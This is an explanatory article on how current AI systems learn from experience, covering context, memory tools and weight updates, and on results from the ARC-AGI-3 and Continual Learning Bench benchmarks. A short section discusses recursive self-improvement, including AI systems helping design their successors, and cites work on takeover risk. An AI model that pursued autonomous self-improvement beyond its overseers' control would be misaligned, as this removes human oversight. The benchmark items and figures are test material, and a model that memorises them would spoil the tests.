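# How quickly current AI systems learn from experience, and whether this limits self-improvement

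## What it means for an AI system to learn, and what is in dispute

An AI system learns when experience improves what it does. Most systems in wide use in 2026 do nearly all of their learning before release. A developer trains a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, on an enormous amount of data and then releases it. After that, its inner workings stay the same however many people use it. A separate question is whether such a system can also learn after release, from a user's corrections or its own failed attempts. Researchers call this continual learning, which means gaining knowledge and skill from a sequence of experiences while keeping what was useful before. How quickly current systems do this matters to anyone who wants to use them for long jobs. It may also matter for how AI itself develops, because developers have begun to hand part of their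 own research and engineering to AI systems.

### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come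 from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

After release the weights normally stay fixed. What makes one conversation differ from another has to come in through the context, the text and other input that the model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the service as "stateless": with every new message the programmer's software sends the whole conversation again. When a chatbot refers to something the user wrote ten minutes ago, then, those words are in front of it a second time. In a new session with an empty context there is nothing to refer to, since the weights never recorded the exchange. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation between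 messages, but it expires five minutes after the last request. It saves resending and little else.)

Many products seem to remember their users, but the memory is in the harness, the software around a model that feeds it input, stores its notes and carries out its actions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics while a person chats, and the person can open, correct or delete them. On the company's Team and Enterprise plans the feature is off until an owner turns it on, so an office worker may well use an assistant that has no memory of the previous day's chats.

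Developers have reasons not to update a model's weights after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, points out that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every piece of feedback, and that enough updates from even well-meaning users could make it lose its original training. It also cites the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned that safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps changing.

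### Three time scales

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to enter supplier invoices in its books. The firm treats equipment that costs less than $2,500 as an expense, and anything more expensive as an asset to write off over several years. The assistant uses a $5,000 threshold by default, so it wrongly records a $3,000 printer as an expense.

The first time scale is a single session. The accountant types a correction, which enters the context, and the assistant books the next $3,000 scanner as the firm wants. This is in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It can be very quick, since one sentence was enough, but it lasts only until the session ends and may weaken before then. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites findings that performance can drop sharply as the text in the context grows. Harnesses also often handle long sessions by compaction,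 which replaces the full record with a summary and loses whatever the summary leaves out. If the $2,500 rule came up once, four hundred invoices ago, it could be lost.

The second time scale is across sessions, where an assistant can learn in two ways. The simpler way is to write things down. Anthropic offers programmers a memory tool that lets Claude check a folder of files before it starts a task and save what it has learned to the same folder. The assistant writes "equipment under $2,500: expense" and reads the line the next morning. The accountant can read it too, and change it when the rule changes. But a note helps only if it is in the context when the assistant needs it. As notes pile up, an old one can rank so low in search results that the assistant never retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". *Task-Specific Agent Memory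 For Continual Learning* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a rule from one kind of task can turn up in the instructions for another, as if the assistant began to apply the equipment threshold to office rent.

The firm could instead change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on several thousand corrected entries. The assistant would then follow the rule without seeing a note, and might also do better on purchases that no note covers. But fine-tuning is slower and more expensive than writing a note, and it is hard to undo. If the threshold rises to $3,000 next year, nobody can update the rule by editing one line in the weights.

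The third time scale is the model generation. The developer trains a new model, with better methods and perhaps more accounting material, and every customer gets it at once. It may do bookkeeping better on its first day than the old assistant ever did. It will still not have this firm's threshold unless the firm's records were in the training data. The saved notes can carry over to the new model because they are ordinary text, but changes to the old model's weights do not.

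Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, similarly divide post-release learning into learning in the context, in an external store and in the system's own parameters. They say the first two are already widely used, while researchers are still working on the third. They exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning from continual learning because neither is a continuous and autonomous response to experience. That suits their purpose, which is to test systems that drift after release. Excluding new releases, the third time scale, would be a mistake when asking how fast AI improves, because models can get much better from one release to the next even if no copy in use ever learns anything that lasts.

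*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of AI systems on sequences of professional assignments, puts the whole process in one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for what the harness retains (notes, saved skills), e for the experience available at step n, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. If a model's weights are fixed, only s changes. The accounting notes are an example of a change in s, while the fine-tuning job changes θ.

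### Forgetting, plasticity and transfer

Changing θ can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. For example, the assistant might become noticeably worse at drafting letters after its accounting course. Researchers have known of this problem since 1989. It reflects a tradeoff between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep what was learned before. A network whose weights barely change forgets little but also learns little. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also describes cases of plasticity loss, in which earlier training leaves a network less able to learn later tasks.

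The same essay adds that earlier learning can speed up later learning, which a simple balance between stability and plasticity leaves out. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, for example, learns the next one faster. According to the essay, this is where current language models are weakest. They have been exposed to a huge number of tasks, but they cannot always learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as that practice might suggest.

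### Telling learning apart from ability

A system adapts when it improves at a task through experience of that task or its environment. It generalises when it performs well on cases that differ from those it learned from. If the assistant books printers correctly after being corrected about them, it has adapted. If it then also books a $2,600 coffee machine correctly, it has generalised from the correction. A system can do either without the other. An assistant that stores every corrected invoice and looks up exact matches adapts without generalising. A model with fixed weights and no notes may deal well with a type of contract it has never met because of its original training. It learns nothing in doing so, though its performance is easy to mistake for learning.

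A high score after a month of work is weak evidence of learning, because the system might score almost as well without its memory of that month. If an assistant books 92% of invoices correctly at the end of the month but would book 90% correctly with its memory wiped, the month added two percentage points. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing the same system's scores with its accumulated memory and after a reset. The difference is a better guide to learning than the final score, although a system that starts at 98% can gain at most two points.

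### What "fast" can mean

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People who call a learner fast often mean that it is sample-efficient, but they may also mean that it needs few actions, little computation, little elapsed time or little money.

An invented case shows how widely measures of learning speed can differ. Two assistants must learn to file expense claims, to the same standard of accuracy, in a program that neither has used. Assistant A gets eight corrected examples, then tries out the menus and reasons at length about each attempt, using eight chips for five hours. Assistant B is first fine-tuned on 2,000 past claims, using one chip for ten hours, and then needs very little practice in the program. An hour on one chip costs $3, and a clerk charges 75 cents to check each example.

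| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected examples | 8 | 2,000 |
| Actions in the program | 600 | 50 |
| Computation, in chip-hours | 40 | 10 |
| Time on the clock | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost | $126 | $1,530 |

Assistant A learns faster when measured by examples, time or money, and B learns faster when measured by actions or computation. This ranking can change with the circumstances. If the firm's archive already holds 2,000 checked claims, the firm doesn't have to pay the clerk, so B costs $30 against $120 for A and becomes the faster learner by money. Which measure matters depends on what is scarce. Where each action can break something, as with a robot arm or a live payments system, 600 attempts may be too risky.

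People also disagree about whether to include pre-training examples when counting how many a system needs to learn a task. Assistant A needed only eight examples, but it had already been pre-trained on billions or trillions of others. Comparisons with human learners depend heavily on whether those are counted. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to weight updates under very tight limits on computation, although a system that learned while in use would have to work under something like those limits.

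### Two senses of self-improvement

The idea that AI could improve AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. The term "self-improvement" is now used loosely. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds it applied to models that revise their own answers, training a model on data it generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. These uses fall into two broad senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

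In one sense, our assistant changes itself a little each time it adds a note, but *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the word "recursive" for a lasting change that makes later improvements easier. In the notation above, adding notes about invoices changes only s, while adopting a better method for deciding which notes to keep changes the learning procedure U. *ReSI* (2026) reports a similar distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who separates self-modification and improvement within a fixed algorithm from recursive improvement, in which each version is better at optimising the next. A system can alter itself quite deeply without improving recursively. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model edited its own weights and did somewhat better at mathematics, but each session started from the original weights, so the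 gains did not accumulate.

In the other sense, AI helps people build its successor. For example, an engineer might ask a model to write training code, then use that code to produce a better model some months later. The first model's weights do not change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that such a loop can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computing hardware together, and that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that each round makes the next one easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says weaker loops that still involve people are "arguably already at play".

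It is unclear how much the second sense depends on learning from experience. *Continual Learning Exam* arranges learners in five tiers. In the first, fixed rules determine what the system keeps from its experience. In the second, the system decides this for itself as it works, and in the third it does so in unfamiliar domains. Only in the fourth does it design its own investigations of a research problem, and in the fifth it also chooses the problems. According to the paper, products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork have reached the first tier and show signs of the second. But each tier requires all those below it, which builds in the assumption that a system must learn from experience before it can design research. The scale therefore has no place for a model that designs excellent experiments but retains nothing from them, though a laboratory might find such a model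 very useful.

### The dispute

Some researchers and commentators hold that weak learning from experience keeps current systems from improving themselves autonomously. They argue that research takes a long time and relies heavily on lessons from earlier failures, so a system that starts each project afresh will repeat its mistakes unless a person steps in. Others answer that researchers are already making progress on the problem, or that developers can work around it with longer contexts, better notes and frequent retraining, so that the laboratory accumulates experience even if an individual model does not. Transformer found the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever closer to the first view, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, closer to the second. Another reply is that comparing models with people is misleading. *What are the real problems of continual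 learning?* concedes that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but that the model may still produce new insights in it. Self-improvement could also be limited by something else, such as how quickly anyone can check whether a proposed improvement is real, which *From AGI to ASI* names as one reason self-improvement might fizzle out.

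## ARC-AGI-3: working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

Within one session, a model with fixed weights can learn only through its context. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning with 135 small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups differ mainly in how much of its earlier play and reasoning the model can still use.

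### How the games work

The earlier puzzles in the series, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), were static. A few pairs of coloured grids illustrated a rule, and the test-taker had to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead, and the player has to act to get information. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

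The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on ideas that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what came before. The Foundation tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to enter its moves.

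In the game cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left, a pattern to copy in paint. One key turns the container and another dips it or pours paint. A newcomer who tries the keys soon sees both effects. Connecting them is harder, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The container's direction controls which side gets the paint, so the player should turn it to match the pattern before dipping it. The player also has to guess that the pattern is the goal.

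ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eleven people tried the game cd82. Eight finished all six levels, and two never got past the second. The participants were members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to finish it.

The Foundation kept only games that at least two people had solved, which is what it means when it reports that humans can solve 100% of them. A typical person does much worse. In the 25 public games, for which ARC Prize published full results, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games used for official scores are harder. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto claims that people reliably score above 90%, which seems inconsistent with those figures.

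### Scoring by actions

For each level that a model completes, the Foundation compares the number of actions the model took, *a*, with a human reference, *h*:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human reference is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100% on the level. A model that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The last figure is only arithmetic, because the Foundation saves money by stopping a model that reaches five times the human median. The lowest score for a completed level in this example is therefore (10/50)², or 4%. A model that beats the human reference earns a small bonus. (The text of the paper caps a level at 115%, although the printed formula squares the cap and so allows 132%.)

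Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game like cd82, the weights add up to 21, and the first level is worth 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8%. A model that plays two levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14.3%. The total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on early levels can't make up for failing later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

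ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, so a model can reason for pages before each move without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore measures learning speed by how much interaction a player needs, which is only one meaning of "fast".

At launch, the human reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. In April 2026 the Foundation replaced it with the median player among those who finished the level. It explained that in at least one game an unlucky early choice could put the best route out of reach, so a very fast run might be partly due to luck. It estimated that this change and the new bonus together added about half a percentage point to scores. The July and September scores below use this median, so "human level" in those results excludes everyone who gave up.

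The Decoder has criticized the squared penalty too, warning that machines and humans "aren't measured on the same scale", since a model that wins with ten times as many actions as a human gets 1% rather than 10%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defends squaring by arguing that a plain ratio would give half credit for taking twice as many actions, making near-human play harder to tell from much weaker play. The Foundation also wants to discourage blind search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

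The penalty cannot explain the scores below 1%. A model that finished every level just before the cut-off would have scored 4%, so models below 1% were mostly failing to finish levels. The criticism is stronger for mid-range scores, because quite different learners can get the same score. A score near 30% could come from finishing every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions, or from playing half the levels of each six-level game at human pace and failing the rest.

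### How the models of spring 2026 failed

ARC Prize examined 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

Models most often failed by noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had noted by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. Models also mistook the games for ones they had seen in training. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a simulation of sand or as the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It, and it treated another game, ls20, as Breakout. The resemblances were superficial, but GPT-5.5 spent its moves testing rules from those other games.

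A third failure is the most relevant to learning, because Opus 4.7 learned something false from a level it won. In the game ka59, it beat the first level at a respectable pace, in 37 actions, while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The next one required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. The first of the seven levels is worth 3.6% of the game's total score, and Opus earned 2.04%.

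ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often stated the right one but failed to commit to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This diagnosis needs some caution because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that drew out more explicit descriptions. A model may also keep reopening a question because it can no longer see the reasoning that settled it. OpenAI's tests of a later model soon made this explanation more plausible.

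### From below 1% to 99.9%

The table gives scores on the 55 "semi-private" games, which the Foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models.

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
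| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In June, the ARC Prize Foundation reworded its instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The models at the top of the table might therefore have done somewhat better under the later wording.

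Claude Opus 5 made what was then the largest jump between models under the official set-up. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten, although the Foundation had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the format became public, had trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did.

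Some evidence for this comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

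The Foundation had seen something similar when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles. The model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt did not include the colour code. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. For this reason, it designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones. Still, a model that has practised on thousands of invented games could need fewer moves to understand a new one. That would be a real skill, but the model would have done part of the learning before the test began.

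### What each harness preserves

Soon after Opus 5's result, OpenAI questioned the low score of its own GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the two features of the official harness that OpenAI blamed. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past actions and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early observations.

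OpenAI reran the games, keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six levels of the game cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first. OpenAI's baseline was 13.3%, not the leaderboard's 7.8%, so the 38.3% isn't safely comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared them.

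Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable if testers reported them along with the cost. The Foundation had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. In its early tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness contained strategies that people had supplied, and these worked only in some cases. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, contain no hints about any game.

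By September the Foundation was reporting results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

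| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's weights were the same throughout, so the difference between the columns comes from what it could remember within a game. With its memory intact, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, 34 points more than at maximum effort with only its own notes. Thinking more before each move could only partly make up for the lost memory, and it took a lot of compute.

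In the Standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Preserving hidden reasoning also seems to explain only part of the improvement. There should have been little of it to preserve at the "none" setting, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points, presumably because the model kept a more usable record of the game.

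EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. The Standard harness also tests how well a model chooses what to write down. The 99.9% is the better guide to how quickly an AI product can learn during a session, since a customer can have the memory features switched on.

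### Astra compared with people

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Chollet's team found that once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays with about human efficiency. They had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when the models eventually won. By this measure, Astra learned the games faster than the typical person who finished them, though it did not necessarily outplay the best person on each level.

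Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In s5i5, a game with parts that extend and retract, it wrote "14+=(59,11)" to record that clicking the cell at those coordinates would lengthen the part coloured 14. It wrote plans in the same shorthand, for example "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game it tracked the turn number along with the player's position, direction and load. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. The notes turn separate observations into rules that the model can plan with, which is close to the step that Opus 4.7 missed in cd82.

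Astra went further when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the patrols' movements. It used another program to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so Astra's performance in this harness is not directly comparable with theirs.

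People cost much less per game than Astra, though Astra needed fewer actions. The Foundation paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. That is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, and its best run on the Standard harness cost about $475 per game. Human attempts often fail, so the cost per solved game is a fairer comparison. If people solved 42% of attempts, as they did on the public set, each solved game would cost about $35, roughly a tenth of what Astra cost. ARC Prize also priced the electricity equivalent of the energy a tester's brain uses, at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

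### Limits of the result

ARC Prize describes Astra's result as a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and a fixed goal. If a key rotates the container once, it will do so every time in the same situation, so one careful trial can settle what the key does. Many practical jobs involve noisy, delayed feedback, which is almost absent from ARC-AGI-3. A salesperson who changes an email and gets more replies can't tell from one attempt whether the change helped, and may wait weeks for the next result.

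Astra also keeps nothing once a game ends. Its notes last only through the levels of one game and its weights never change, so it would have to work out the rules of cd82 again in a new session. The benchmark does not test whether playing earlier games makes a player better at later ones, which would require a sequence of related tasks.

The Foundation planned to release a new version of the benchmark every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with Knoop. In April, onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported that the Foundation was recruiting someone to lead ARC-AGI-4. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how future benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

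## Continual Learning Bench: improving over a sequence of related tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether work on earlier tasks makes a system better at later ones, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test. It gave twelve AI systems six sequences of related problems and scored each system both with its accumulated experience and with its memory wiped after every problem. Experience usually helped, but the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, closed only 25.4% of the gap between its memoryless score and the maximum. Software built to manage memory did not clearly outperform keeping the full history.

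### Six tasks with something to learn

A string of ordinary test questions can't measure this kind of learning, because solving one usually does little to help with the next. Parth Asawa, the Berkeley doctoral student who leads the project, gives the example of a mathematics competition in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a talk published by the AI data company Snorkel AI, a partner in the work. His team instead wrote sequences of problems that share a hidden structure. The structure has to be particular to the task, so that a model can't already know it from training, and the early problems have to reveal something useful for the later ones. Two or three specialists in the relevant field reviewed each task.

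| Task | Problems | What the system does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40 | Answers questions about an unfamiliar database | The layout and quirks of the tables |
| Sales | 12 | Forecasts demand for a furniture retailer | Growth rates and the effect of prices |
| Radio spectrum | 90 | Lists the occupied channels in a radio band | A fixed set of transmitters, often silent |
| Code | 19 | Fixes bugs in two Python projects | Where things are and how to run the tests |
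| Cohort studies | 20 | Estimates survival with a fictional disease | Traits that predict survival in every study |
| Poker | 120 | Plays against three types of opponent | Each opponent's fixed habits |

Conditions also change partway through each sequence. In the poker task, a second opponent replaces the first, who later returns. The bug fixes move from one project to the other. In the radio task, the transmitters are the same throughout, but some stay silent for the first 30 scans, so only what the system can detect changes. The database task is harsher because some of what the system has learned becomes false.

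### The database task

The database covers 150,000 Amazon products, divided equally among office products, electronics and musical instruments. The designers disguised the column names, so that "prc" means price and "vrf" marks a verified purchase. They stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. They added decoys, such as an out-of-date rating column filled in for only 30% of office products.

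The system gets 40 questions in plain English, one at a time, and can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each. A correct answer after *q* queries earns

r = 1 − q/15

and a wrong answer earns nothing. Question 8, for example, asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. A system that has already found the electronics reviews in a table called "g2_reviews", and knows what "vrf" means, needs one query and earns 14/15, or 93%. A system that starts from nothing needs two or three and earns 87% or 80%.

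After question 20, the designers migrate the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices, "prc_v2", but leave the old "prc" column in place, so a query that uses "prc" still runs but returns an outdated price. They also split the review dates for musical instruments into year and month columns, delete 30% of the original dates, and replace one table with a new version. Much of what the system learned earlier remains correct, including which tables belong to electronics. Asawa said in the talk that the testers tell the system about the migration and about its wrong answers, so it doesn't have to notice the change itself. It still has to work out which of its old facts to discard.

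### Measuring gain

Asawa and colleagues measure learning by gain, the difference between a system's reward with its past experience and without it. For problem *t*:

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(without)

Suppose two models answer every database question correctly. The stronger one uses 6 queries per question whether or not it remembers the earlier questions, so its reward is always 0.6. The weaker one uses 12 queries per question without memory, for a reward of 0.2, and averages 9 with memory, for a reward of 0.4. The stronger model has the higher reward even when both have memory, but its gain from memory is zero, while the weaker model's is 0.2.

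The six tasks use different units, such as queries saved or poker winnings. To combine them, the team divides the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (r̄(with) − r̄(without)) / (r_max − r̄(without))

The weaker model gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.8 (from 0.2 to 1), so its normalised gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Gain is negative if past experience makes a system worse.

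Even a perfect learner could not reach the maximum, r_max. In the database task, r_max requires 40 correct answers without any queries, but even someone who knew the database perfectly would have to query it to count the verified purchases. In the radio task, it requires a complete list of transmitters from the first scan, before many of them have appeared. Sonnet's 25.4% therefore understates how much it gained relative to a perfect learner, though by how much is unknown.

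### Full history against memory tools

The simplest systems kept the entire record of their work in context. Others used one of three memory tools. With the notepad, the model writes its own notes and receives them at the start of each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant for each step. ACE updates a "playbook" after every problem. Continual Learning Bench also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps one continuous conversation and compacts it as it grows.

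| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
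| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% ± 4.7 | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% ± 3.4 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% ± 4.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Normalised reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory, so a negative figure means the system did worse than that baseline. The table omits OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which gained 14.6% but had too few runs for an error range.

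The error ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and those of the top five systems overlap, so their order means little. The real uncertainty is larger because the team ran each system without memory only once per task, and the ranges don't include the noise in that baseline. In the code task, for example, GPT-5.4 without memory scored 8.1 in the Mem0 set-up and 10.0 in the ACE set-up. Mem0's gain on that task is therefore nearly twice ACE's, although ACE scored slightly higher with memory.

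The fairest way to judge the memory tools is to compare them on the same model. Sonnet gained about seven points less with the notepad than with the full history. GPT-5.4 gained less than half as much with either the notepad or ACE as with the full history, and ACE cost more than three times as much. But Mem0 matched the full history on both gain and cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad than with the full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the Mem0 result doesn't support that.

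Asawa suggested two possible reasons for the weak results of the more elaborate systems. A model may rely too heavily on notes it has already written, which makes them harder to revise when new information arrives. Extra processing can also fill the context with irrelevant material. He called the design of better memory harnesses an open question.

### Large gains in sales, almost none in poker

The averages hide big differences between tasks. The next table gives normalised gain for four of the systems, calculated from the paper's totals for each task.

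| Task | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 71% | 75% | 57% | 42% |
| Database | 25% | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| Radio spectrum | 24% | 23% | 38% | 20% |
| Code | 23% | 8% | 7% | 27% |
| Cohort studies | 7% | 16% | −2% | −3% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | −4% | −2% |

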